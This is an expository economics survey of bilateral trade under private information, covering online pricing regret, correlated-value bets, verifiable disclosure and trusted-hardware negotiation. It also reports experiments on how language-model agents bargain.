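Suppose a new buyer and a new seller arrive in each round, and the platform doesn't know the priors. It posts a price, and they trade if both accept. Traders who won't return have no reason to refuse a good price in the hope of a better one later.

Regret is the standard measure of how well the platform learns. After T rounds, it equals the total gains from trade that the best fixed price would have achieved minus the total the platform achieved. For the slot, the best price yields 1/8 per round and a price of 0.4 yields 0.12, so a platform that always posts 0.4 has an expected regret of 0.005T. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round tends to zero.

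Even then, the platform's average gains for the slot approach 1/8, below the first-best 1/6. Learning makes up for not knowing the priors, but each trader's valuation remains private. For some priors, the best fixed price achieves almost none of the first-best gains.

Learning is hard when the platform sees only acceptances and refusals. Suppose the seller's cost is 0 or x and the buyer's valuation is x or 1, with equal probabilities, and x is an unknown number near 0.5. A price of exactly x allows every worthwhile trade, and the average gain is 0.5. At a slightly higher price, buyers with valuation x refuse, and at a slightly lower one, sellers with cost x refuse. Either error reduces the average gain to about 0.375. If the platform saw the valuations, it would soon learn x. Acceptances and refusals can narrow the range but never identify x exactly, so the platform loses about 0.125 in every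 round.

The platform can solve this problem with a small subsidy. It can offer the seller slightly more than x and charge the buyer slightly less, which allows all the trades at little cost. It can finance the subsidy by first charging buyers more than it pays sellers.

The table gives the best possible rates, up to logarithmic factors. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025) completed the list in *Tight Regret Bounds for Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade*. In the correlated case, valuations within a round may depend on each other, but they come from the same distribution in every round. In the adversarial case, an opponent chooses all the valuations in advance.

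| What the platform sees | When the budget must balance | Independent | Correlated | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both valuations | Every round | √T | √T | T |
| Both valuations | Over all rounds | √T | √T | √T |
| Acceptances and refusals | Every round | T | T | T |
| Acceptances and refusals | Over all rounds | T^(2/3) | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) |

Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret over a million rounds is 1,000 at the √T rate, 10,000 at T^(2/3) and about 32,000 at T^(3/4). These are worst-case rates. With the slot's uniform priors, a price of 0.49 is almost as good as 0.5, so the platform doesn't need to find the exact price.

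For independent valuations, Chen and colleagues' method first accumulates a profit of order T^(2/3). It then compares about T^(1/3) candidate prices and eliminates the worse ones in stages, using the earlier profit to cover its deficits. The platform only needs to see whether a trade took place, and knowing which trader refused doesn't improve the rate.

The rates improve further if the platform may end with a loss. *Better Regret Rates in Bilateral Trade via Sublinear Budget Violation* (2025) allows a total deficit that grows more slowly than T. In *Contextual Online Bilateral Trade* (2026), the platform sees d features relevant to each deal before it sets prices. A total deficit of order d log d, which doesn't grow with T, then makes up for not knowing which trader refused. Babaioff and colleagues point out that posting a higher price to the buyer than to the seller helps the platform learn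 but can't improve the outcome of that round.

A platform that wants to maximize its own profit can aim for more than the best fixed prices would earn. *Nearly Tight Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* shows that a platform that sees the traders' bids can approach the profit of the best dominant-strategy mechanism, with a regret of about √T, if valuations always come from the same distribution. If an adversary chooses the valuations, the platform can't be sure of approaching more than two thirds of that profit. *Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026) considers a platform that sees only whether each trade took place, and improves on an earlier T^(3/4) rate for learning the best pair of posted prices.

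### Pricing from one observed valuation

When buyers and sellers have the same prior, the platform can secure half of the first-best gains by using a single past valuation as the price.

The price p, the cost c and the valuation v are then three independent draws from one distribution. Trade happens when c is the lowest and v the highest, which is one of six equally likely orders. The gain from trade, v − c, is then the range of the three draws. Let D be the average distance between two draws. The three distances between pairs add up to twice the range, so the range averages 3D/2 and the expected gains are one sixth of that, or D/4. The first best is D/2, because v exceeds c half the time.

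This rule also guarantees three quarters of first-best welfare. *Single-Sample Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (Hajiaghayi, Peng and Shin, 2026) studies a broker who has one past valuation from each side, charges the buyer the higher one and pays the seller the lower one. With this broker, the guarantees fall to 7/24 of the gains (about 29%) and two thirds of welfare. For the slot, the gains average 1/20 and the broker earns 1/60 on average, but it would earn 1/24 if it knew the priors.

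The guarantees for gains are weaker if the priors for buyers and sellers differ but a buyer's valuation is at least as likely as a seller's to exceed any given amount. Using a past buyer's valuation as the price for both sides then secures at least a quarter of the first-best gains. A broker can instead charge the buyer a past buyer's valuation and pay the seller a past seller's valuation, with no trade if the first is lower than the second. This secures at least an eighth of the first-best gains.

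## Correlated valuations and verifiable information

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that the two valuations are independent and that neither agent can check the other's report. If valuations are correlated, a designer can make each agent bet on what the other will report, with odds set so that an agent expects to lose only by lying. If agents can prove their valuations, they cannot lie. Either change can make trade efficient without a subsidy, but the bets often require an outsider to take the other side, and agents can prove their valuations only if evidence of them exists.

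### A bet on the other agent's report

In an earlier example, the seller's cost was 0 or 11 and the buyer's valuation was 1 or 12. With independent valuations, efficient trade required a subsidy of 2. Suppose instead that both valuations depend on the demand for computing, so they tend to be high or low together. If one agent's valuation is high, the other's is also high with probability 0.8, and if one is low, the other is also low with probability 0.8.

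Each agent now makes a side bet with a third party, winning 1 if the two reports match and losing 4 if they don't. If the other agent is honest, an honest agent expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 from the bet. A liar faces the opposite odds and expects 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −3. The bet costs honest agents nothing on average, so it doesn't discourage them from participating.

Suppose the agents trade at a price halfway between their reports, except when the seller reports 11 and the buyer reports 1. A buyer with valuation 12 expects to gain 1.6 from trade if it is honest and 2.3 if it claims a valuation of 1. By lying, it gains 0.7 on the trade but loses 3 on the bet, so it does better by being honest. The seller's incentives are symmetric. Every worthwhile trade takes place, and the third party breaks even on average.

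A much smaller bet would be enough here, but the stakes grow quickly as the correlation weakens. If the reports of honest agents match with probability ρ and a lie gains g, the smallest fair bet that removes the gain pays g(1 − ρ)/(2ρ − 1) on a match and costs gρ/(2ρ − 1) otherwise.

| Chance of a match | Gain from lying without a bet | Bet pays on a match | Bet costs otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
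| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| 60% | 1.90 | 3.80 | 5.70 |
| 51% | 2.44 | 59.8 | 62.2 |
| 50.1% | 2.49 | 622 | 625 |

At exactly 50%, liars and honest agents face the same odds, so no bet can separate them.

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean (1985, 1988) developed this method for auctions with finitely many possible valuations. It works if each type of agent, defined by its valuation, has beliefs about the other agents that are not a weighted average of other types' beliefs. Agents then gain nothing by lying, so the auctioneer can take the entire surplus by charging each type exactly what it expects to gain.

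McAfee and Reny (1992) extended the method to continuous valuations and to trade between a buyer and a seller. Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2013), in *Optimality versus Practicality in Market Design*, give the payment formulas. In a simple special case, a buyer with any valuation v thinks the seller's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between v − 1 and v + 1. If they trade, the seller receives the buyer's reported valuation, so reporting its true cost is a dominant strategy for the seller. The buyer pays its reported valuation minus 0.5 if it gets the item, and 0.5 if it doesn't.

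An honest buyer trades half the time, gaining 0.5 when it trades and losing 0.5 when it doesn't. A buyer whose report is off by x, for x up to 1, expects to lose x²/2. The buyer therefore does best by reporting honestly, every worthwhile trade happens, and the seller gets all the gains. The third party loses 0.5 each time they trade and collects 0.5 each time they don't.

### Who takes the other side

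The traders can't simply bet with each other. If the seller took the buyer's bet, it would receive 4 whenever their reports differed, and it could make them more likely to differ by lying. In the example with two valuations each, any side payment between the traders that strengthens one agent's incentive to be honest weakens the other's by the same amount.

Two traders can still trade efficiently without outside help if their valuations are correlated strongly enough, because an agent who lies then rarely gets to trade at the better price. Suppose there is a 90% chance that both valuations are low or both are high. The traders can set a price of 0.8 when both are low, 11.2 when both are high, and 6 when the seller's cost is 0 and the buyer's valuation is 12. A buyer with valuation 12 then expects to gain 1.32 by being honest and 1.12 by claiming a valuation of 1.

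If the chance of a match is 80%, the price when both valuations are low would have to be at least 1.2 to prevent this lie, and a buyer whose valuation really is 1 would then refuse to take part. In this example, strict balance and full efficiency are compatible only if that chance is at least 5/6.

Kunimoto and Zhang (2026), in *The interplay of interdependence and correlation in bilateral trade*, also found that stronger positive correlation helps in a model with two types per agent. Efficient trade becomes harder if one agent's information affects what the item is worth to the other. They give a condition that is necessary for strict balance and sufficient in the two-type model, but not sufficient in general. Satterthwaite and colleagues credit Kosenok and Severinov (2008) with necessary and sufficient conditions on the prior for the case of finitely many valuations.

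A group of three or more agents may not need an outsider. A third agent can take a bet on whether the other two agents' reports match, since its own report doesn't affect the bet's outcome. This helps explain why correlation can make efficiency possible in large groups, as Pesendorfer found for pollution claims. Each resident's report about the harm can be compared with neighbours' reports, while residents elsewhere take the bets.

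### Guarantees when the traders are alone

Requiring payments to balance on every deal, rather than only on average, does not reduce the achievable gains from trade when valuations are independent, but it can eliminate almost all of them when valuations are correlated. Babaioff and colleagues cite an unpublished 2024 manuscript by Rubinstein and Wang, which shows that no strictly balanced Bayesian mechanism guarantees a constant share of the first-best gains for all correlated priors. Nobody yet knows whether a mechanism that may keep money but never adds any can do better.

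Social welfare is again easier to approximate. Dobzinski and Shaulker proved in *Bilateral Trade with Correlated Values* (2023) that letting the buyer make the offer still guarantees 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of first-best welfare. But if truthful reporting must be a dominant strategy for both agents, no strictly budget-balanced rule guarantees any constant share, whereas a fixed price guarantees 73.8% when valuations are independent.

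To see why fixed prices fail, suppose the seller's cost is 1, 20, 400 or a later number in this sequence, and the buyer's valuation is always ten times the cost. The probability of each pair is inversely proportional to the buyer's valuation, so every pair contributes equally to first-best welfare. Any fixed price allows trade in at most one pair. With ten pairs, the best fixed price achieves only 19% of first-best welfare. A buyer making an offer can work out the cost from its own valuation, offer that amount and trade every time. Babaioff and colleagues proved that dominant-strategy rules have no constant guarantee even if they can burn money.

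### Why the bets rarely work in practice

The bets require agents who can afford large losses. At a 51% chance of a match, an honest agent in the example has a 49% chance of losing 62, although no valuation exceeds 12 and the average surplus is about 3.5. If an agent can lose at most 12, the chance of a match must be at least 55%. A risk-averse agent would also want compensation for accepting such a bet, which could easily exceed the value of the trade.

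Small errors in the prior matter too. If the designer assumes a 51% chance of a match and the true figure is 50%, an honest agent expects to lose 1.2 on the bet. A buyer with valuation 1 expects to gain only 0.25 from trade, so it refuses to take part. Satterthwaite and colleagues relate this weakness to Robert Wilson's (1987) criticism that mechanism design relies too much on rules that depend on the agents' beliefs, which no real institution can observe.

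The third party is also vulnerable to collusion. Suppose a seller with cost 0 and a buyer with valuation 12 coordinate their reports. If they report honestly, they lose 8 in total on the original side bets, which paid 1 for a win and cost 4 for a loss. If the buyer instead reports a valuation of 1, they win 2 in total and still trade the slot. If every such pair does this, the third party loses 1 per deal on average.

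Neeman (2004) raised a deeper objection, which is that the method works only if an agent's beliefs reveal its preferences. Suppose each agent's valuation is the current demand for computing, which both know, plus a private part that depends on its own deadlines. The valuations are correlated through demand, but if the deadlines are independent, then at any given level of demand, buyers with different deadlines have the same beliefs about the seller and value every bet equally. Bets can therefore reveal the level of demand but not the deadlines, so the agents still face the original problem at each level of demand.

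This objection seems the most damaging for the slot. Limited funds and risk aversion matter less when the correlation is strong, but even then an agent may know things about its own needs from which it can infer nothing about anyone else.

In large markets, the bets are hardly worth using. Satterthwaite and colleagues extended McAfee and Reny's mechanism to m buyers and m sellers and compared it with an ordinary double auction. In their computations, the auction's inefficiency could be negligible with only 8 or 16 traders on each side. Under the efficient mechanism, a buyer who fails to trade suffers a loss that doesn't disappear as the market grows, and the largest subsidy that may be needed in an unfavorable outcome rises in proportion to m.

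### Proof instead of reports

An eager agent earns an information rent because it can imitate a reluctant one. If the buyer shows the contract that determines what the slot is worth to it, and the seller shows its job queue, neither can imitate a reluctant agent. However, they may choose not to disclose this information.

Suppose the price is halfway between the buyer's and seller's valuations, and the seller assumes that a silent buyer has the average valuation of all silent buyers. Any buyer below that average gains by proving its valuation. The average among the remaining silent buyers then rises, so more of them gain by disclosing, until only buyers with the highest valuation stay silent. Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each described this process, known as unravelling, in 1981.

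Unravelling can fail if proof is expensive or if others aren't sure the agent could provide it. It can also fail if the proof reveals something else that the other side could exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this last problem with two countries on the verge of war over a territory. The second country is either weak or strong. If it is strong, it can prove this by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack.

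For example, suppose a strong second country would win with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3, and a war costs each side 0.1 of the territory's value. If the first country thinks its opponent is probably weak, it offers 0.2. A strong opponent expects 0.6 from war, so it refuses and they fight. With inspections, the first country would offer 0.6, but it would also attack the weak point. The strong country is therefore better off fighting than admitting inspectors, and the two lose a total of 0.2 in a war they could have avoided.

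### Programs that disclose on conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure depend on what the other side has committed to do with the information. The strong country admits inspectors only if the first country has already committed to offering 0.7 to a strong opponent and not exploiting the weak point. Both countries then do better than they would in a war.

The idea builds on program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. The players submit programs that can read each other's source code, rather than choosing actions themselves. In a prisoner's dilemma, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself makes cooperation an equilibrium, because it defects against anyone who submits a different program.

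DiGiovanni and Clifton add private information. Each agent's program checks the other programs and discloses its owner's type only to agents who submitted the agreed programs. If all agents did, the programs carry out the outcome chosen for the true types. If one agent submitted a different program, the others disclose their types to one another but not to that agent, and punish it.

Their theorem states that such programs can achieve any feasible outcome in which every type expects at least as much as it could secure against the harshest punishment by agents whose types it doesn't know. Every equilibrium also meets these two conditions.

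For the processor slot, the harshest punishment is a refusal to trade, so the second condition is the ordinary participation constraint. The programs can disclose c and v, transfer the slot whenever v exceeds c, and set the price halfway between them. The buyer's expected gain is then v²/4 and the seller's is (1 − c)²/4. Neither is negative, and their sum averages 1/6, so the programs achieve the full first-best gains without a subsidy.

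The conditions don't include incentive compatibility. A buyer with v = 0.75 would still like the other program to treat it as a buyer with v = 0.5, but it can't prove a valuation it doesn't have, and if it proves nothing, there is no trade. Françoise Forges (2013) studied programs that could make conditional commitments but couldn't verify types. Their outcomes still had to be incentive compatible, so the impossibility theorem would still apply to the slot.

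Unconditional disclosure is sometimes enough. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), points out that the strong country could prove its strength without conditions if it were able to hide its weak point. Conditional disclosure matters when proving strength also reveals the weak point. Such cases may be common for AI agents if the only way to prove one fact is to share source code or neural network parameters, which may contain other exploitable information.

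Programs that cooperate only with exact copies are fragile, because a harmless difference in the code leads to punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a program that simulates the others and cooperates if they would disclose and cooperate. Two such programs could simulate each other forever. To prevent this, each simulation has a small probability ε of disclosing and cooperating unconditionally, and a shared random signal makes all the programs do so together.

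This makes the programs slightly exploitable. An agent that submits a different program can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, which is about 2% for ε = 0.01. The programs also occasionally punish others that would have cooperated.

DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their model as an ideal standard that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time could meet. An agent must show that the code it has shared controls its behavior, and the code may reveal the private information. The agents must also aim for compatible outcomes. If one agent's program accepts only an equal split of the surplus and the other's accepts only a split that gives it two thirds, the agents may punish each other even though both are willing to disclose.

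### Negotiating inside secure hardware

One way to let agents inspect private information without keeping it is to put copies of the agents in a sealed environment. Modern processors offer something close to this, called a trusted execution environment. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) explains that it keeps data secret even from the computer's operator, prevents tampering, and produces an attestation, a cryptographic proof of which code is running. Researchers have nonetheless extracted secrets from such environments by observing cache timing and memory access patterns.

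In *NDAI*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) use this hardware to address an old problem in selling ideas. An investor won't pay for an invention without seeing it, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it.

Suppose an invention is worth 0.8 with the investor's help and 0.4 without it. If the investor can use whatever it sees, the inventor discloses nothing and keeps 0.4. Under an NDAI agreement, each side sends an AI agent into the secure environment, where the inventor's agent discloses the invention and the two agents bargain over a price. The hardware releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor if both agents accept, and deletes everything if either declines. In the model, the agents split the additional 0.4 equally, so the price is 0.6 and the investor gains 0.2.

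Hardware providers must gain more from protecting the secret than from stealing it. Stephenson and colleagues propose dividing the secret among several providers, so that a certain number would have to collude to read it. In their formula, if each breach has a 50% chance of detection, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth up to the penalty for being caught. If three providers would have to collude, the limit is 21 times the penalty. An inventor with a more valuable secret can disclose only part of it. When agents in the model make mistakes, a cap on the investor's budget and a minimum price for the inventor preserve most of the gains.

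These benefits depend on agents behaving differently when they are protected. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested this in 2,000 runs with ten language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model represented an inventor answering an investor's questions about one of ten inventions. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored how much each answer disclosed, including its own answers, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

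| What the inventor's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in secure hardware | 0.303 |
| It was in secure hardware | 0.445 |
| It was in secure hardware, and the attestation passed | 0.468 |
| It was in secure hardware, but the attestation failed | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less when the attestation failed than when they had only the claim. Their responses to a successful attestation varied widely: Claude Sonnet 4.6's average disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models reliably recognize danger but not safety. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, models that could negotiate in a protected setting exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances.

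Caution may be reasonable, however. The experiment simulated the attestations without secure hardware, so the models that disclosed the most had trusted a false claim. A language model has only the text it is given and can't easily tell a real attestation from an invented one. Its owner can check the attestation beforehand and tell the model how much to disclose, which may be safer than letting the model decide.

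### What hardware cannot prove

An invention is a favorable case because the investor's agent can judge its value by inspecting it. The value of a processor slot to its owner is harder to inspect. Suppose the owner's agent reads the owner's cost from a file and bargains inside secure hardware. An attestation can prove that the agent read 0.5 and followed its code, but not that giving up the slot would cost the owner 0.5. An owner whose true cost is 0.25 has the same reason to write 0.5 in the file as a seller has to overstate its cost in person.

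If the hardware receives only unverified numbers, it is just a trustworthy mediator. The impossibility theorem covers every mediator, so efficient trade of the slot still needs a subsidy of 1/6.

Having the hardware delete failed offers can still be useful. In the split-the-difference game, agents shade their offers more if they expect to reopen negotiations after discovering that they missed a worthwhile deal, and deletion prevents that discovery. But it only protects the second-best outcome and doesn't bring the agents closer to the first best.

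To do better, the hardware needs evidence of the valuation itself. For example, the seller might submit a signed offer from another buyer. If that buyer is genuine, the offer shows that the slot is worth at least the amount offered to the seller. For some artificial agents, the evidence could be the reward function, if the designer can read it.

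## What people and language-model agents achieve in bargaining

The second best is the most that agents can gain when each acts in its own interest. Real bargainers can exceed this limit by being more honest than their interests require, or fall short of it by bargaining badly. In experiments, people have exceeded it by talking before they made offers. Professional car dealers lose far more of the possible gains than private information alone would explain. Language models close most worthwhile deals, but weaker models also accept contracts that lose their owners money.

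### Talking before making an offer

Radner and Schotter (1989), in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, ran eight experiments with the split-the-difference game. Although the game has many bad equilibria, subjects captured a large portion of the gains from trade. Subjects' offers were broadly consistent with the straight-line equilibrium, which achieves the second best when valuations are uniform.

The subjects may not have worked out the equilibrium. Possajennikov and Saran (2018) point out in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players* that people who reason only one or two steps ahead can produce the same average offers. In the slot example, a first-level buyer bids 2v/3 and a second-level buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/9. If a quarter of buyers are first-level and the rest second-level, the average bid is 2v/3 + 1/12, the same as in equilibrium.

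People do even better if they can talk first. Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) found in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* that conversation raised efficiency above the equilibrium level, especially when face to face. Many pairs used the conversation to agree on a single price that reflected both valuations, and then both offered it. In a similar experiment, McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman (2003) compared pairs who talked face to face, wrote to each other or did not communicate before making offers. They also found that communication helped bargainers do better than economic theory predicts.

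A conversation followed by offers is still a voluntary bargaining procedure, so these pairs could exceed the second best only because some of them weren't playing equilibrium strategies. For example, a buyer who truthfully reveals a valuation of 0.75 could often have paid less by claiming 0.6.

Possajennikov and Saran tested a case in which full efficiency is possible in equilibrium. The seller's cost was 10 or 70 and the buyer's valuation was 30 or 90, with equal probabilities. In the only fully efficient equilibrium, a seller with cost 10 and a buyer with valuation 30 both offer 30, while a seller with cost 70 and a buyer with valuation 90 both offer 70. This equilibrium is fragile because a buyer with valuation 90 expects to gain 30 from offering either 70 or 30. It disappears if some traders always offer their true cost or valuation, because a buyer with valuation 30 can then profit by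 bidding less.

The subjects didn't reach full efficiency, even when some of their opponents were computers that always made honest offers. Talking face to face helped, but some subjects still lied about their valuations, and some of these lies led to an impasse. People can therefore recover some of the lost value by talking, but only to the extent that they forgo profitable lies.

### Used-car dealers

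Professional traders may be less forthcoming. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) studied about 265,000 negotiations at American wholesale used-car auctions. Each seller sets a secret reserve price. If the auction price falls short of it, which happens more than two thirds of the time, the buyer and seller bargain by alternating offers.

To judge efficiency, Larsen had to estimate the traders' unobserved valuations. Larsen estimated the distribution of buyers' valuations from the auction prices and used sellers' first responses to put bounds on theirs, since a seller who accepts the auction price must value the car at no more than that price. Larsen then calculated the first best and the second best for this market and compared them with what the traders achieved.

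The second best yields only $9 to $59 less per negotiation than the first best. It misses 3 to 16 percentage points of trades, but these are worth little. Real bargaining falls short of the second best by a further $377 to $1,123 for cars sold by dealers, and by $223 to $834 for cars sold by large institutions such as leasing companies. Private information by itself accounts for only about a fifth of the total loss, even if we combine the largest estimate of the first loss ($59) with the smallest estimate of the second ($223).

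The traders lose 17–23% of the first-best gains on dealers' cars and 12–20% on institutions' cars. About 35% of negotiations fail, and in more than half of these the buyer valued the car more than the seller did.

Larsen offers three possible explanations for the loss. The traders may be playing one of the many inefficient equilibria, or alternating offers may be a poor procedure in any equilibrium. The second best may also be an unrealistic target, because its rules may be too complicated for traders and its designer would have to know the distributions of their values. In that case, better bargaining could recover only part of the loss.

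### Language models with private limits

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had language models bargain as buyer and seller. The buyer's maximum price and the seller's minimum price were both private, as in the theorem. The two could exchange messages, but only offers made through a separate command were binding. The prompts forbade deals at a loss and suggested tactics such as starting with an aggressive offer. Each negotiation lasted at most ten rounds.

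Five models played both roles against one another and against themselves in 15,000 negotiations. Trade was worthwhile in two thirds of them. The pairs closed 93.9% of the worthwhile deals on average, and at most 1.3% of the others. When a worthwhile deal existed, each model accepted a loss in less than 1% of negotiations.

The last column below shows how often each model, as seller, accepted a loss when no worthwhile deal existed. The other columns cover only cases where a worthwhile deal did exist, and the surplus shares are averaged over completed deals.

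| Model | Deals closed as buyer | Deals closed as seller | Share of surplus as buyer | Share of surplus as seller | Losses accepted as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 95.6% | 47.2% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 72.6% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.4% | 92.1% | 35.1% | 49.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 34.1% | 57.7% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.4% | 94.9% | 24.3% | 57.6% | 1.9% |

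Most of these losses occurred against OpenAI's o3. When o3 was the buyer and no worthwhile deal existed, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5% of the time. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, compared with about twice for the others, and then conceded quickly enough to close most deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer but got the smallest share of the surplus and closed the fewest deals.

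All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may bargain differently. The study doesn't compare its results with the second best, but its price ranges allow a rough comparison. For items taken from Craigslist, the highest reference price is always twice the lowest. With the lowest price set to 1, the seller's minimum c is uniform on [0.6, 0.9] and the buyer's maximum v is uniform on [0.4, 2.1]. A deal's virtual surplus is then 2(v − c) − 1.5, so the gain v − c must average at least 0.75 across deals.

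The second best satisfies this condition by ruling out deals worth less than about 0.14. It closes 89% of worthwhile deals and keeps 99% of the gains. No voluntary procedure can close a larger share in equilibrium, because the excluded deals are the ones with the lowest virtual surplus. The models' average is higher, at 93.9%, but it also includes Amazon products with other price ranges. Like people who talk first, the models seem to close more deals than they would in equilibrium. They may still capture less value than the second best, because the deals they fail to close can be valuable.

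Training can make models bargain harder. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in most cases, but when the larger model was a seller against GPT-4.1, the proportion of worthwhile deals it closed fell from 97% to 49%. Reinforcement learning then raised that proportion to 99%, but the model's share of the surplus fell to about its original level.

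The reward for the second stage partly explains the reversal. Models received no outcome reward whether they walked away from a bad deal or accepted one at a loss, so the training encouraged them to close deals. When no worthwhile deal existed, the smaller model accepted a loss 6.5% of the time when selling to o3-mini, up from 4% before any training. Better rewards might avoid this, but the experiment still suggests that the high deal rates of untrained models may not last once developers train them to bargain for their owners.

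### When only the buyer has a secret

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The seller makes a product for 30 per unit and the buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40. The two negotiate a quantity and a total payment over at most ten rounds.

In the 2,160 main negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the first-best surplus, not counting the cost of delay. The results depended strongly on the models' capability. "Loss-making" in the table means that at least one side agreed to an expected loss.

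| Models | Agreement | Share of first-best surplus | Average rounds | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

These results don't contradict the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which requires private information on both sides. Here the seller's cost is public, and both sides know that some trade is worthwhile. Suppose the seller charges a fixed fee of 500 plus its cost of 30 for each unit. The buyer then orders the efficient quantity, which is 80 units if demand is high and 40 if it is low. After the fee, the buyer expects a profit of about 1,661 with high demand or about 461 with low demand, so it is willing to sign in either case without a subsidy. Liang and Xu's equilibrium benchmark reaches almost exactly 100% of the first-best surplus before delay costs.

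The theorem assumes that nobody accepts an expected loss, so the weakest models' loss-making contracts are a separate reason why it doesn't apply to them. When an agent accepts such a loss, its owner in effect pays the subsidy. In the slot example, the expected-externality mechanism could make trade fully efficient if every type tolerated an expected loss of up to 1/12.

The models accepted these losses by mistake, since they had been prompted to reject unprofitable contracts. In 79% of these errors, a buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from reselling the goods. Two older models without reasoning accounted for nearly all the loss-making contracts. An automatic profit check before signing would be a simple safeguard, though it would also remove the subsidy.

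Even in this easier problem, buyers sometimes used their private information strategically. Liang and Xu classified the agents' reasoning turn by turn and found that high-demand buyers imitated low-demand ones in 13.8% of turns on average, while low-demand buyers imitated high-demand ones in 1.3%. High-demand buyers also ordered 7.1% less than the efficient quantity, which is consistent with imitation but doesn't prove that imitation caused the shortfall.

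The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark. Under the discount rates in the prompts, the delay would eliminate 21–34% of the first-best surplus. This figure is best read as a stress test, because a round between language models takes only seconds. If people have to approve each offer, the losses from delay could again be large.

The division of the surplus also depended on the provider. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers received 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. But a model's results against itself are a poor guide to how it will do against others. The buyer got 79% when Alibaba's flagship model sold to Google's, and 61% when Google's sold to Alibaba's.

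Liang and Xu describe two other cases of agents bargaining with each other. In Anthropic's Project Deal, Claude agents traded employees' real belongings without human intervention during the negotiations. More capable agents bought for less and sold for more, but this finding is about how the gains were divided, not their total. Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition in which 286 people wrote prompts for AI agents, which then took part in 182,812 negotiations with each other. They found that the strategy in the prompt was a central driver of the results.

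### The case for Coasean bargaining by agents

If agents can negotiate this cheaply, they might settle disputes that people now leave to regulators. Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that the private deals Coase described rarely happen because it costs too much to find the affected people, negotiate with them and enforce an agreement. A personal AI agent could do all three at little cost.

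In one of Krier's examples, a child with asthma lives on a street that a delivery truck wants to use. The family's agent broadcasts a price for entering the street, and the truck's agent compares it with the cost of a detour. The truck then either pays the families on the street or takes the detour. Automated escrow and reputation systems would replace most lawsuits, but courts would still enforce contracts when necessary.

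Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect agents to reduce the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. But they warn of new frictions, such as congestion and prices made deliberately hard to compare. They regard the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

In the slot example, suppose that drafting and enforcing each deal costs 0.2. Trade is then worthwhile only if v − c exceeds 0.2. The first-best gains are 0.8³/6, or about 0.085, and the second-best gains are 9 × 0.8³/64, or 0.072. If agents eliminate the cost, the first-best gains rise to 0.167 and the second-best gains to 0.141. The achievable gains almost double, which supports the proponents.

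But the second best is 84% of the first best in both cases. The earlier calculation of information rents included no search, drafting or enforcement costs, so eliminating those costs can't eliminate the rents. The rents arise because each side profits from misstating its valuation, however fast or articulate its negotiator is.

Krier wants each agent to be a loyal advocate for its owner, and a loyal advocate will exaggerate when that helps its owner. Suppose one family suffers harm c from the truck and the detour costs v, with the usual uniform priors. If the family's agent sets the price, its best price is (1 + c)/2. With c = 0.2, it asks for 0.6. A truck with a detour cost of 0.5 then takes the detour, although a deal would have created a surplus of 0.3. An agent that asked only for the true harm would close this deal, but the payment would only offset the family's harm.

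To deal with people who name absurd prices, Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer could join a "bargaining club". Each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same price. Krier argues that honesty is then best, because an exaggerated figure can prevent the deal but can't raise the payment.

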